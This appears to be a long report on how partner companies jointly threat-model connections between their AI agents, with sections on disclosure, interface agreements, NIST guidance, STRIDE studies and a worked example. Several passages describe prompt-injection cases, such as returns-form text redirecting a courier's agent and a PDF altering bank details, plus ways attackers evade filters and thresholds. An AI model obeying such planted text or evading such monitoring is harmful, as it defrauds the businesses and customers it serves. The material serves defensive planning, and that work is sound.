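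Some organisations already publish their threat models. Kohnfelder and Shostack list the open-source projects curl and Kubernetes, Apple and Google's system for warning people of contact with COVID cases, and Meta's private processing for AI tools in WhatsApp. Many objections to the COVID system had concerned designs that critics only imagined, and the public document answered them. The list doesn't come from a formal survey, and it leans towards open-source projects and companies with privacy work to promote. Companies with poor threat models were unlikely to volunteer them. The examples suggest that publishing is practical, but nobody has measured whether it leads to more attacks or fewer.

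Kohnfelder and Shostack argue that publishing a threat model should not help attackers, because it describes how a company has secured its product. If reading it would help an attacker, they say, the product probably has a hole the company should close. The only exceptions they have met were products already on sale that had to stay compatible with older versions, and they think customers should know about those weaknesses too. They follow the principle of open design, under which security should never depend on hiding how a system works.

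They also argue that determined attackers work out how to attack a system on their own. Iran presumably kept the workings of its Natanz nuclear plant secret, and the Stuxnet worm apparently succeeded there anyway. This argument is less convincing, because few attackers have the resources that Stuxnet took. The parcel thief had only a returns form and a guess about how the courier's agent worked, so secrecy might well have stopped someone like that.

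### Cutting a model down for outsiders

Kohnfelder and Shostack describe nine steps for turning an internal threat model into a public one. Most are editorial, such as collecting the documents, removing unrelated material and getting sign-off. The hard steps are deciding what to remove and checking what the remaining text reveals.

Suppose the payment company's internal model contains this entry: "Rule 14 (owner J. Patel, ticket 2231) holds bank changes for review above three per hour per client. Clients on the old system skip this rule until March." Before sharing the entry, the company can remove the employee's name, the ticket number and the threshold, and state instead that automatic checks hold unusual changes for a person to review. Kohnfelder and Shostack compare this to the way banknote printers keep some details secret to help detect forgeries, although everyone knows such details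 exist. The company would also need to explain "the old system" to outsiders.

The sentence about March is harder to handle. The company will want to delete it, but Kohnfelder and Shostack warn that leaving out a real, unfixed threat gives attackers a good hint. They would rather the company used the review to fix the problem. If it can't do that before March, it should at least tell the insurer whether the insurer is among the unprotected clients.

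They advise against removing threats that the company has already dealt with from its threat model, because readers would assume it had missed them. The company can drop a threat only if a redesign has eliminated it, for example by removing the network connection an attacker would have used. If a company could drop every threat it had dealt with, it could reduce its model to one sentence saying so, which would be useless to a customer.

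### Sharing under a confidentiality agreement

Kohnfelder and Shostack consider sharing a threat model privately better than nothing but less valuable than publishing it. Fewer people can check the work, and prospective customers find a privately shared model burdensome to evaluate. They may also receive it too late to affect a purchase. A hospital comparing infusion pumps would want to know early that one pump sends its logs only to the manufacturer's cloud, but at that stage the hospital hasn't signed anything with any manufacturer.

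These drawbacks matter less for a joint threat model. The insurer and the payment company have already chosen each other, and hardly anyone else needs an analysis of the connection between them. Publishing makes more sense for a supplier with many customers. Salesloft, for example, could have published one account of how it stored tokens and what a thief could do with them.

That would also save work on supplier questionnaires. A supplier's threat model can show a customer dangers it hadn't thought to ask about. The questionnaire could then cover only facts that the published model leaves out or that change often, such as how many tokens the supplier holds. Both sides should answer one, since the courier also needs to know where the retailer's text comes from.

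### Defences that lose their value once known

Nobody has a complete fix for prompt injection, so companies can't fully follow the advice to fix a weakness instead of hiding it. Their filters and monitoring catch only some attacks, and how many they catch depends partly on what the attacker knows. Lee and Tiwari's special symbol, for example, failed against most attacks once they rewrote the malicious text to get around it.

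An attacker who has an agent's instructions and knows which model it runs on can build a copy and try thousands of phrasings in private. Without that information, the attacker has to experiment on the real agent, where any failed attempt might raise an alarm. Secrecy therefore slows attackers down, and some will give up.

Monitoring thresholds are the clearest example. The payment company can't fix its limit of three changes an hour the way it would fix a bug, because any limit lets something through unless a person reviews every change. A thief who had to find the limit by trial and error would risk getting caught, and publishing the limit would remove that risk.

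Sometimes a partner could profit from the information it is asked to keep secret. For example, a procurement agent's spending limit protects the buyer against a runaway agent, but it is also what the seller would most like to know. A confidentiality agreement wouldn't help much, since it mainly stops the seller from telling other people.

The partners' agents could leak a joint threat model. If the partners keep it in a shared folder that the agents can search, a malicious message might get an agent to reveal it, much as Unit 42's research assistant extracted another agent's instructions. The partners should store the threat model where no agent in the pipeline can read it.

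These are good reasons not to publish an agent's instructions, filter rules or thresholds, but much weaker reasons to hide its overall design. The insurer's fixed form has no field for bank details, so it protects the garage even from a thief who has studied it. For each defence on their list, partners can usefully discuss what would happen if the thief had read about it. If the defence would fail, they need another one behind it.

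### What the other company needs to know

A reasonable test for disclosure is whether the partner would act differently if it had the information. The retailer would have changed its returns form if it had known that a language model at the courier read the reason for each return, but knowing the exact wording of the model's instructions would have made no difference. The table applies this test to the usual contents of an agent's threat model.

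| Part of the threat model | What the partner needs | What can stay private |
|---|---|---|
| Actions that each type of message can trigger | The full list | Nothing |
| Text that comes from outsiders, and fields that a language model reads | The full list | Nothing |
| People who can cut the connection or revoke tokens | Names and contact details | Nothing |
| The agent's instructions | A summary of how the agent should treat the partner's messages | The exact wording |
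| Results of attack tests | The types of attack, number of trials and success rates | The malicious text that worked |
| Monitoring | What it covers and how quickly a person responds | Thresholds and filter rules |
| Unfixed weaknesses | Any that could harm the partner, with a way to limit the damage | Those that affect only the owner |
| Spending limits | Confirmation that a limit exists and that software enforces it | The amount |

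A true summary can still mislead. If the payment company tells the insurer that a person reviews unusual changes, the insurer may think the reviewer would notice a single fraudulent change. The payment company could offer to cover any loss from frauds that fall below its threshold. It could then keep the threshold secret and would have a financial reason to choose it carefully.

Some older evidence suggests that partial sharing can work nearly as well as full sharing, although that evidence concerns a different kind of information. Freudiger, De Cristofaro and Brito (2014), in *Privacy-Friendly Collaboration for Cyber Threat Mitigation*, used two months of data on suspicious internet addresses to test how well organisations could predict their next attackers. Organisations that shared only information about attackers they had in common did almost as well as those that shared everything. How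 organisations chose their partners also mattered, and with some methods sharing barely helped.

The method used cryptography to let two organisations find the entries their lists shared without revealing the rest. The insurer and the payment company could use it to compare lists of bank accounts linked to fraud. It wouldn't have helped the retailer and the courier, because they disagreed about how to treat a text field, and neither had a list that would have included that problem.

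### Dividing the work in the car industry

Once partners have decided what to tell each other, they have to divide the work. Reid and colleagues leave this to the partners' agreement, but the car industry has a more detailed model. A car maker may buy a control unit from a supplier that gets its chips and basic software from other companies, and a weakness in any part can endanger the car. The standard ISO/SAE 21434 (ISO, 2021) sets requirements for dividing security activities between customer and supplier, who record the division in a cybersecurity interface agreement.

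Car makers have a strong reason to follow the standard, because it helps them meet a UN cybersecurity regulation that new vehicles must satisfy to be approved. The German car industry's association, the VDA, offers a template in its *Recommendation for Cyber Security Interface Agreement (CSIA), with reference to ISO/SAE 21434* (2021). The template covers about 40 documents, with columns for who is responsible for each, who approves it, who supports the work and who only needs to know about it. These three rows are simplified from the template.

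| Document | Car maker | Supplier | What they exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack paths | Responsible for the threat analysis | Analyses its own component, to check the car maker's requirements | A short version to keep, and the full version "at location" |
| Triggers for an incident | Shares responsibility | Shares responsibility | How much information is enough to declare an event or incident |
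| Procedures for ending security support | Shares responsibility | Shares responsibility | Notice of outside changes that limit their ability to respond |

"At location" appears in most rows, apparently meaning that the partner may read the full document at its owner's premises but not take it away. This is a practical compromise for agents too. The insurer's security officer could look at the payment company's threshold on a screen and judge whether it was sensible. The officer might remember the number but would have no copy to leak.

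The row on triggers shows that partners can agree on what counts as an incident without revealing how they detect one. The insurer needs to know that it will get a call if the payment company finds even one fraudulent change of bank details, but not which software rule detects the change.

For attack paths, the template has the supplier compare the car maker's requirements with a separate analysis of its own component. Such a comparison could catch a problem like the parcel theft, provided both companies wrote down their assumptions. If they exchanged only short versions, the assumption about the returns form might easily have been cut. An interface agreement records who performs an analysis but not what each company relies on the other to do, so partners still need an assumption list.

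*Yours, Mine and Ours*, a paper from the self-driving car company Motional, uses questionnaires to guide the interface agreement with a supplier. The first is a disclosure statement that gives a snapshot of the supplier's security capabilities, and the second assesses how mature its processes are. Companies connecting agents could also assess partners before dividing the work, since there is little point in making a partner responsible for attack tests if it has nobody who can run them.

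### Where the car model breaks down for agents

The car industry's division of work depends on a supply chain in which the customer usually sets the requirements. The retailer buys deliveries from the courier, but neither company designs the other's agent, and a small retailer has little influence over a national courier. There is also no equivalent of vehicle approval to make either company sign.

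The supply chain can also include companies that aren't party to the agreement. Sii Poland, an engineering company, advises a car maker's direct suppliers to coordinate a three-way agreement with the car maker and their own suppliers. For an agent, the third party is often the language model's provider, which may have many customers and is unlikely to negotiate responsibilities with each one. The courier therefore has to answer to the retailer for the model's behaviour, even though it can't control how the provider trains or updates the model.

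Signing an agreement doesn't ensure that anyone keeps the analysis current. Jamil, ben Othmane and Valani (2021), in *Threat Modeling of Cyber-Physical Systems in Practice*, interviewed 11 security experts, including several from companies that build vehicles. They found that organisations often failed to update their threat models after changing a system. One expert at a vehicle company said that car makers could not do continuous threat modelling correctly. The sample is small, and the study appeared in the same year as the standard, so it provides little evidence on whether the standard has since helped. A car's software normally changes less often than an agent's instructions, so the problem is likely to be worse for agents.

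### Stages of a connection between separate systems

*Managing the Security of Information Exchanges* (Dempsey, Pillitteri and Regenscheid, 2021) is a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) for organisations that exchange information but don't control each other's systems. It divides a connection's life into four phases: planning, establishing, maintaining and discontinuing it. The guide, SP 800-47 Revision 1, is for federal agencies, but other organisations may use it voluntarily.

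Planning has six steps, which the insurer and the payment company could follow in this order:

1. They form a joint planning team of managers, system owners and security staff from both companies.
2. The team defines the purpose of the connection and its likely costs and risks.
3. Each company checks the security of its own systems through its usual risk process.
4. The team works out how to protect the exchange, including who reports incidents, who may pass the data on and how the companies will coordinate changes.
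5. The team writes the agreements.
6. A senior official at each company approves or rejects them.

A joint threat modelling session fits best in the fourth step. By then the companies know what they want to connect, but they haven't signed anything and can still change the design. The guide's list for this step includes checking whether the two organisations' database fields have compatible names. That check would help with the claim amount that meant one thing to the insurer and another to the payment company, although the team would also need to compare definitions.

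An interconnection security agreement covers the technical requirements and usually includes a drawing of the connection, while a memorandum covers the purpose, each organisation's responsibilities and who pays. Keeping the technical details out of the memorandum helps with secrecy, because a manager can read it without seeing how the defences work. Dempsey and colleagues also point out that the agreements themselves can contain sensitive information and need protection.

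To establish the connection, the companies configure their defences and test them, away from live systems if possible. They compare the results with requirements both approved in advance, fix any problems and test again. After switching the connection on, they watch the logs closely for an agreed period. These steps carry over easily to agents, and such a test should have caught the open internet connection at Irregular.

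In the maintenance phase, the companies report incidents, repeat their security assessments and tell each other about planned changes. They also review whether they still need the connection. When they end the connection, they try to avoid disrupting each other's systems, but in an emergency they may cut it immediately. If agents use the connection, the companies must also revoke every access token, because Context.ai's users remained exposed after a server was shut down.

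### Low-value information with high-value effects

Dempsey and colleagues match the amount of paperwork to the harm that would follow if the information leaked, changed or became unavailable. If that harm would be low, organisations exchanging information through a web service may need only a contract and an entry in a tracking system. If it would be greater, they need further agreements on how to protect and use the information.

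This approach can go wrong when an agent reads the information. A customer's reason for returning a pair of shoes looks harmless, so a planning team would probably put it in the lowest category. In the parcel theft, that text redirected somebody else's parcel. The team could have rated it correctly by considering what would happen if a thief wrote the text, but for that it needed to know what the courier's agent could do with it.

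Partners should therefore rate each crossing by both the sensitivity of a message's contents and the most harmful action the message could trigger. Under that rule, the companies would have scrutinised the returns form as closely as a direct request to redirect a parcel. If they had then stopped return requests from triggering redirections, they could have lowered the rating.

### When the model or the prompt changes

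The car industry's agreements and the NIST guide assume that a system stays much the same until somebody announces a change. Dempsey and colleagues recommend a forum in which both organisations review changes that could affect the connection, such as new software or settings. But an engineer can rewrite an agent's instructions in a minute without thinking of it as an upgrade. The model's provider may also release a new version or retire the old one. An agent with a memory store can start behaving differently even when nobody has changed anything.

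Changing an agent's model can invalidate earlier tests. In Papadopoulos and colleagues' experiment, agents' resistance to a planted ideology depended on which model they ran on. A partner that tested an agent in March therefore knows little about how it will behave in June on a different model.

The partners could agree on the changes that require a new test: a different model, a new tool or permission, and any edit to the instructions for handling the partner's messages. Announcing every edited sentence would be unworkable, because the retailer would get dozens of notices about the tone of the courier's messages and would probably stop reading them before an important one arrived. An interface agreement for agents might contain a row like this one.

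| Activity | Who does it | Who hears about it | What they exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the agreed attack tests after a relevant change | The company that made the change | The partner, before the new version goes live | The number of trials and the success rate, with full records open to inspection |

The number of trials matters because a single refusal proves little. The partners also need to replace some of the tests regularly. Otherwise an engineer may adjust the agent until it passes those tests, even though a slightly different attack still works.

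Some events outside either company should also lead to a review. Kohnfelder and Shostack suggest updating a threat model when a prominent incident elsewhere reveals a new tactic, and asking whether the same attack could work on one's own product. The Drift theft would have been a good reason for a review at any company whose supplier held tokens on its behalf.

### Confidentiality terms and court cases

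A confidentiality agreement for a joint session has to specify what the parties may not reveal and for how long. Dempsey and colleagues note that these agreements can last for a fixed period or indefinitely. A monitoring threshold may be out of date in six months, but the layout of a payment system could stay sensitive for years, so one period may not suit both.

The agreement also needs exceptions. If the insurer learns in a session that a shared supplier's tokens are exposed, it should be free to warn the other customers, or at least to make the supplier warn them within a set time. Otherwise, the agreement could protect the supplier's reputation while a thief uses the tokens. The partners should also decide whether their staff may enter session notes into an AI assistant, which could pass them to another company.

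A confidentiality agreement generally can't stop a court from ordering a company to hand over its records. Freudiger and colleagues list the risk of revealing negligence among the reasons organisations hesitate to share security data. A note that the payment company knew about unprotected clients and did nothing until March could be damaging in a lawsuit.

Lawyers may respond by telling staff to write less down. That would make the session much less useful, because nobody could check later who had agreed to do what. It also wouldn't change what the company knew. A record that gives the reason for a decision, the person responsible and the date of the fix may even help the company show that it acted reasonably. Reassuring statements also carry legal risks. Kohnfelder and Shostack suggest, partly as a joke, that US regulators might treat a claim to have dealt with every threat as deceptive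 if it proved false.

### Competitors in the same room

Competition law matters when rivals attend, as they might when a supplier invites several large customers to discuss how it stores their tokens. The customers can safely discuss how a thief would use a stolen token, but they should avoid discussing prices, customer lists or business plans. They also need legal advice before agreeing to stop using a supplier until it fixes a problem, because a joint boycott can be illegal.

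The supplier can avoid some of this by asking customers separately what each of their tokens can reach. It needs the answers to estimate what its store of tokens is worth to a thief, but the customers don't need to see one another's answers. The supplier could present only the total at the meeting.

### Temporary legal protection in the United States

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives US companies some legal protection when they share information about cyber threats. It covers sharing with the government and among companies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015*. The law firm Wiley's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* lists an antitrust exemption and protection for confidential communications with lawyers among the act's provisions.

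Companies planning a session for January 2027 can't yet count on this protection, because the law's latest extension runs only until 11 December 2026. The law expired on 30 September 2025, and Congress revived it that November and has extended it twice since. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, has repeatedly opposed renewing it unchanged, according to *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (Defense One, 2026). In November, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend the law through 2035.

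Even if Congress renews the law, it may not cover everything in a joint threat model. It applies to "cyber threat indicators and defensive measures", according to Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026*. The hidden sentence from a malicious PDF would probably qualify, and so might a filter that blocks it. A diagram of the insurer's claims system and a note that the payment company has decided to accept a risk are less likely to qualify, so the partners' own contract has to protect them.

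### Documentation duties in the European Union

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require makers of many technology products to include a cybersecurity risk assessment in their technical documentation, starting in late 2027 according to Kohnfelder and Shostack. Under EU product rules, manufacturers keep this documentation mainly for the authorities, and business partners have no general right to read it. Medical device makers already give threat models to US regulators without publishing them. So Kohnfelder and Shostack go too far when they call the duty "tantamount to requiring" published threat models.

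The Act will also require products to come with information about known or foreseeable circumstances, including foreseeable misuse, that could create significant cybersecurity risks. This requirement is more useful to partners, since a company selling an agent that may obey instructions hidden in a customer's document would arguably have to warn its buyers.

The Act covers products, however, and many companies use agents that a supplier runs entirely on its own servers. Such a service may fall outside the Act unless it is part of a product the supplier sells. If it does, the customer would have to ask for the same information in its contract. The Australian government already advises buyers of industrial control technology to ask for a "full and detailed threat model", as Kohnfelder and Shostack point out.

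## What studies and joint exercises show about running sessions

Once partners have agreed what to disclose and who does which task, they have to hold the session, often with people who have never met. Many of the problems researchers have found in threat modelling inside single companies would probably be worse with two companies taking part. This is an inference, because none of the studies below observed separate companies modelling a connection between their systems.

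### Interviews at seven Dutch organisations

*Threat modeling state of practice in Dutch organizations* (Verreydt, Yskout and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest account of everyday practice. Between August 2022 and February 2023, the researchers held ten interviews with 13 people at seven organisations, each with thousands of employees, in sectors such as finance, energy and transport.

All seven did their threat modelling in-house. When they bought software or had another company host it, they sometimes needed that company's help, and the help they got depended on its documentation and the maturity of its security. Fixes were slow. One participant said that getting an outside host to fix an issue meant opening a ticket and then, probably, long exchanges by email and phone. A supplier that attends the session hears about the problem straight away, although its engineers may still have other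 priorities.

Participants said that in one case, threat modelling during procurement later prevented a ransomware attack. This supports holding a joint session before anyone signs a contract, but it is a single anecdote without details of the attack.

The sample is skewed towards people who like threat modelling, so the interviewees' complaints about it are more convincing than their praise. The Dutch National Cyber Security Centre sponsored the research and supplied the contacts, and most interviewees promoted the practice at work. None came from an organisation that had tried it and given up.

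### Old diagrams, long meetings and weak follow-up

Participants said the system documentation they received was rarely up to date, so they spent the start of many sessions correcting the diagram. In a joint session, both companies could bring outdated diagrams, and neither could spot the errors in the other's. It would help if an engineer from each company checked their half of the diagram against the running system before the meeting.

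Even with two accurate drawings, partners may miss threats that come from connecting their systems. In *Threat Modeling at Scale*, a paper for the software industry group SAFECode, Siddhi and Coles write that teams mostly miss the threats created by connecting components, because nobody has drawn the whole system. One workaround they describe is an overview diagram of the connections, with a separate page for each component. This would suit partners, who could share the overview and keep most of the other pages private.

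The Dutch organisations also struggled with scope. Teams that started early didn't yet know what they were building, while teams that started late had too much to cover. One participant preferred to invite only the architect most involved, because having several led to long discussions. A joint session needs at least one architect from each company, so the partners should agree on the list of crossings beforehand.

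People also read the same threat model differently. One participant warned that distant parts of an organisation have to be careful "purely on language alone" when they start working together. The insurer and the payment company had this problem with the claim amount, and had no shared management or office to help them notice it.

Long sessions lost people's attention, particularly when one or two participants dominated or the discussion got too technical. Two companies could easily make this problem worse by sending everyone who might have a view. Several short meetings, each about one crossing between their systems, seem more promising than a full day.

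Follow-up was the weakest part. Teams usually decided for themselves what to do about the findings, and if the product's owner had other priorities, nothing happened. One participant thought inconsistent diagrams were a smaller problem than teams assuming that another team would deal with an issue. This risk is even greater between partner organisations, so each row of the assumption list needs a named person and a date, and somebody has to follow up with that person.

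Most participants wanted teams to choose threat modelling freely, because people who have to do it tend to tick boxes or stop writing things down. This is a problem for joint work, since sessions between companies will often take place only because a contract requires them. The contract could reduce the problem by requiring a list of checked assumptions and letting the engineers decide how to produce it.

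A facilitator from the security team usually guided the sessions. In a joint session, a facilitator employed by one partner might avoid that partner's weak points, perhaps without meaning to. *Threat modeling in Dutch organizations* (Sion, Verreydt and Yskout, 2023), the longer report on the same interviews, describes an organisation that hired an outside expert to introduce threat modelling. A participant valued the expert partly for not sharing the organisation's biases. Partners could hire an outsider to play a similar role between them.

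Threat modelling takes considerable time even within one company. *Threat modeling: from infancy to maturity* (Yskout, Heyman and colleagues, 2020) examined 20 projects by Toreon, a Belgian firm that sells threat modelling. Each project typically involved about ten people from the business and technical sides and took Toreon's experts 69 hours on average, not counting anyone else's time. The sessions were sometimes chaotic and overlooked parts of the system, so an expert went through the model again alone. When a system changed, repeating the whole process was often the only practical option. Partners will not do that every time someone edits an agent's instructions, which is another reason to keep the joint model small.

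### How many threats a team finds

Controlled studies give some idea of what a session produces. In the first, *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen had a total of 57 master's students apply STRIDE to a newspaper's digital publishing system over three successive years. They compared the threats each team reported with a catalogue of those that applied to its diagram. Most of the reported threats were correct, but the teams missed about two thirds of the applicable ones.

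The best student team found 53 threats and missed two, while the worst found eight and missed 52. Teams that spent longer did not reliably find more, and the students didn't seem to realise how much they had overlooked. Partner organisations could easily leave a joint session with the same false confidence.

In *Two architectural threat analysis techniques compared*, Tuma and Scandariato tested two ways of applying STRIDE with 110 students. Some teams examined individual elements of the diagram, such as a sensor or a database, while others examined interactions, such as a sensor sending data to a gateway. The teams that examined interactions missed 51% of the threats, against 38% for the others, even though their approach seems better suited to connections between companies. The more complicated reference chart for interactions may have made their task harder.

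*A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (Mbaka and Tuma, 2022) repeated the comparison with 45 students, most of whom worked in pairs. It found no significant difference in accuracy or speed between the variants, but did not count missed threats. One pair submitted 70 threats, of which seven were correct, so a long list can be mostly wrong.

Professionals took part in only one of these experiments. *Finding Security Threats That Matter*, by Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, reports on 15 participants at two automotive companies. At each company, two teams analysed the same system with different methods.

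| Study | Participants | Correct threats per hour | Share of reports that were wrong | Share of threats missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scandariato and colleagues | 57 students | 0.5 to 1.8 | 19% to 24% | 64% to 69% |
| Tuma and Scandariato | 110 students | 3.3 to 4.4 | About 40% | 38% to 51% |
| Mbaka and Tuma | 45 students | 2.5 to 3.6 | 57% to 60% | Not counted |
| Tuma and colleagues | 15 people at two companies | 2.6 to 5.7 | 0% to 56% | Not counted |

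The rows are hard to compare because the systems and marking rules differed. At one automotive company, for instance, the researchers marked 13 threats wrong only because the team had written too little to judge them. The "missed" column measures how much of a list of applicable threats each team covered, and nobody attacked the systems to see which omissions mattered.

In all three student experiments, teams identified fewer threats of repudiation and elevation of privilege than of tampering, information disclosure or denial of service. Partners need to worry about these two in particular, because they may dispute who requested something, and an agent may act on authority that the sender never had. The parcel theft was an elevation of privilege. *TRACE* (2026), which proposes a different method, criticises STRIDE's categories for leaving out who the actor is and whether anyone authorised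 the action. The playbook derived from OWASP's guide covers both in its check of each crossing.

### What two lists reveal about a third

The automotive study also shows that the threats found depend heavily on who does the analysis. At the first company, a truck maker, the two teams found 12 and 13 correct threats, but only six were the same. At the second, the teams found 40 and 32, with 14 in common.

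These overlaps allow a rough estimate of how many threats both teams missed. At the truck maker, the second team found six of the first team's 12 threats, or half. If it found half of all the threats, its 13 would put the total at about 26. The teams found 19 between them, so both missed about seven. The same calculation for the second company gives about 91 threats, of which the teams found 58. The true totals could well be higher, because both teams are likely to find the obvious threats, but they could also be lower, because the teams used different methods and may have looked in different places.

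Partners will probably find more threats if each company analyses the crossings alone before they compare lists at the meeting than if they start together. A small overlap between the lists would also suggest that many threats are still missing. The comparison works only if both companies have analysed the same crossings, and it can't reveal a threat that depends on a fact neither company knows.

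One team at each company used a version of STRIDE that considers risk first. Before looking for threats, each team decided what most needed protecting. In the truck maker's system, for example, it was vital that nobody altered the software sent to a vehicle. The truck maker's team then followed that software from its store to the truck and skipped types of threat that didn't affect it. These teams found 8 and 15 high-priority threats, compared with 4 and 6 for the teams using ordinary STRIDE.

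Four teams are too few to settle which method is better. But Tuma and colleagues noticed that many high-priority threats were around trust boundaries, which supports spending the joint session on those boundaries. The payment company and the insurer could start with the garage's bank details and trace everything that might change them.

### Language models as assistants

Language models can list possible threats much faster than people in a meeting can, but the speed helps only if somebody can tell which suggestions apply. Nguyen and colleagues still needed a professional to review their model's list.

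*LLMs' Suitability for Network Security* (2025) describes a narrower test in which five models sorted threats to 5G mobile networks into the six STRIDE types. The highest accuracy was 72%. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok-2 tended to assign fewer wrong labels but miss more correct ones, while Sonar and Gemini 2.5 Pro did the opposite. The researchers warn that wrong or invented answers could lead a company to omit a defence it needs or build one it doesn't need.

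Much stronger models have replaced all five, so the 72% is a poor guide to what an assistant could do now. The test also started from threats already described, but finding them is the hard part of a session. A wrong label may not matter much, since the retailer and the courier could have fixed the parcel theft even if they had filed it under tampering.

Neither experiment tested whether a model helps when no single person understands the whole system. A model given only the retailer's documents would have no more information about the courier's agent than the retailer's engineers had. With documents from both companies, a current model could plausibly find the conflicting assumptions, and two engineers could check each one in a short call.

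Partners may not want to pool all their documents, but they could give the model just the draft assumption lists, which they intend to share anyway. As with a meeting, though, comparing the lists can't expose a false assumption that both companies share.

### A shared diagram for people in different places

Partners in different cities may find it hard to work on the same diagram. Von der Assen, Franco and colleagues built CoReTM, a web tool for people who can't meet in the same room or at the same time (*On Collaborative Threat Modeling*, 2022).

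A questionnaire first recommends a method based on the participants' expertise and the documents they have. Everyone then marks assets and threats with symbols or colours on a shared diagram, which can be new or an existing file. When somebody makes a substantial change, the tool sends it to the others and merges it with their versions. People who join later can leave notes.

The tool also compiles the marked threats into a report and can turn each one into a GitHub task. When an engineer completes the task, the threat model shows the change. This would help with the poor follow-up described in the Dutch interviews, but two companies would still have to agree on whose task list to use and what the other company may see on it.

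Von der Assen and colleagues illustrate the tool with an imagined workshop on Switzerland's COVID certificates, where health officials and software engineers identify threats such as authorised staff entering false test results. They built a working prototype but did not report a trial with real users, so it is unclear whether remote participants would find more threats with it than with a video call and an ordinary drawing program.

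Organisations can run the tool on their own servers, which protects the threat model from outsiders. Partners would also need to protect some material from each other, so they could put only the crossings in the shared workspace.

### What a rehearsal adds

Organisations can use a design session to establish who should respond to an incident, and a rehearsal to test whether those people can. In 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ran two rehearsals of AI security incidents with companies. For the first, in June, more than 50 specialists from government and industry met at a Microsoft office in Reston, Virginia. Over four hours they worked through an invented attack on an AI system and practised sharing information about it. The second, held in September at the San Francisco headquarters of Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, dealt with an incident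 in the financial sector.

CISA used the lessons in its *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, published in January 2025. The playbook lists what a company should report about an incident or a weakness in an AI system, and explains what CISA will do with the information. Taking part is voluntary. The playbook relies partly on the legal protection for sharing information that lapsed for some weeks in autumn 2025.

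The playbook mainly covers reporting to the government and to other companies that might face the same attack. Two partners also need to know how to stop their own agents, which they can rehearse without a government agency.

Suppose the insurer and the payment company rehearse the bank details fraud at half past four on a Friday. Their plan requires the insurer to send a copy of the malicious PDF within an hour. The insurer's security officer finds the file in ten minutes, then learns that the lawyer who has to approve its release has gone home. Meanwhile, the payment company wants to disconnect the insurer's agent, but the engineer on duty isn't allowed to cut off a client. People in a design session would probably have missed both problems, because they would have described the plan as they understood it.

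A rehearsal also brings in people who tend to miss design sessions. Two of the Dutch participants thought incident responders would be useful in threat modelling because they know which attacks happen, but responders rarely had time to attend. They are the main participants in a rehearsal, and the partners can add the lessons to the threat model.

If people only talk through the incident, though, they can repeat the mistakes of the design session. Context.ai's staff might have said that shutting down their servers would end the danger, and nobody in the exercise would have seen that a stolen token still worked. The partners can avoid this by carrying out part of the response. For example, they could create a test token, follow the plan for revoking it, and then try to use it.

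Rehearsals also need incidents that somebody has already thought of, so the design session comes first and supplies them.

### Whether sessions reduce incidents

None of these studies measured whether joint threat modelling led to fewer incidents. Evidence is limited even for threat modelling within a single company. Yskout and colleagues wrote in 2020 that researchers seldom evaluated threat modelling scientifically, and one of the Dutch participants called its value "an article of faith".

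Testing whether joint sessions reduce incidents would take a very large trial. If one connection in 20 has a harmful incident each year and a session halves that risk, researchers would need to follow about 900 connections with a session and 900 without for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Connections between different companies' agents are still rare, so the trial may not be feasible yet. Companies that choose to hold sessions are also likely to be more careful in other ways, so simply comparing them with the rest would make the sessions look more effective than they are.

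A smaller experiment could at least test whether partners find more problems in a joint session. Researchers could build two connected systems, plant several flaws that only someone who understands both systems would notice, and give each system to a different team. Some pairs of teams would hold a joint session, while others would spend the same time exchanging questionnaires. The researchers would then count the planted flaws each pair found.

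One Dutch participant suggested checking whether a penetration test reveals threats missing from the threat model or wrong assumptions in it. After a joint session, partners could authorise a test of both systems and the connection between them, then count how many of the successful attacks were already on their list of threats.

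## A worked session for three organisations

In this example, an insurer and a network of car repair garages want their AI agents to exchange quotes, and a supplier hosts both agents. The companies and figures are invented, but the business is realistic. Reid and colleagues name Allianz's Nemo as an agent that already assesses and resolves simple insurance claims. The procedure combines steps from the sources cited along the way, but it is not an established standard and has no track record as a whole.

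When a driver reports a dent, the insurer's claims agent sends photographs and a claim number to the repair network's quoting agent. The quoting agent reads these and notes from a garage, looks up the price of parts and returns a quote containing a list of prices and a paragraph explaining them. The claims agent can approve quotes of up to £3,000 and order the payment without asking anyone.

The insurer writes the claims agent's instructions, and the repair network writes the quoting agent's. Both agents run on the supplier's platform, and the supplier keeps an access token for each customer's records. The language model comes from a fourth company, which won't attend.

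| When | What happens | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | A call to agree on the mandate and confidentiality terms | 1 hour |
| Week 2 | Each company draws its own diagram and lists threats alone | Half a day |
| Week 3 | First meeting: merge the diagrams and fill in the assumption list | 90 minutes |
| Week 3 | Second meeting: look for threats at each crossing | 90 minutes |
| Week 4 | Third meeting: join up attack paths, rate them and assign owners | 90 minutes |
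| Weeks 5 and 6 | Fixes and joint tests | As needed |
| Week 7 | Officials decide whether to connect, delay or refuse | 45 minutes |

Each participant spends a little over six hours in meetings. The gaps between them give people time to look things up instead of guessing.

### The mandate and the people

The one-page mandate describes the connection, gives the team a small budget and names one official at each company who can refuse to connect. It also sets out how the companies will divide the costs, which Dempsey and colleagues advise settling during planning. Agreement would be harder later, because the company that has to make the cheapest fix may gain nothing from it.

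The insurer and the repair network negotiate prices every year, so the confidentiality terms bar anyone involved in those talks from attending the session or reading its notes. The supplier also works for rival insurers, so it agrees not to tell them anything it learns about this insurer's fraud checks.

Each company sends an engineer who can change its part of the system, a manager whose work depends on it, and a security officer. The UK Department for Education's *Performing threat modelling* recommends involving as many stakeholders as possible, including developers, architects and the service's senior owner. That may work within one organisation, but three companies could easily end up with 25 people in the room. An outside facilitator runs the meetings, and the companies split the fee equally.

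The insurer supplies 60% of the repair network's work, and its claims manager tends to answer for everybody. In *Collaborative Threat Modeling*, the security consultant Avi Douglen suggests asking quiet participants by name, stopping arguments early and moving some disputes out of the meeting. The facilitator follows this advice and has the repair network speak first about its own agent.

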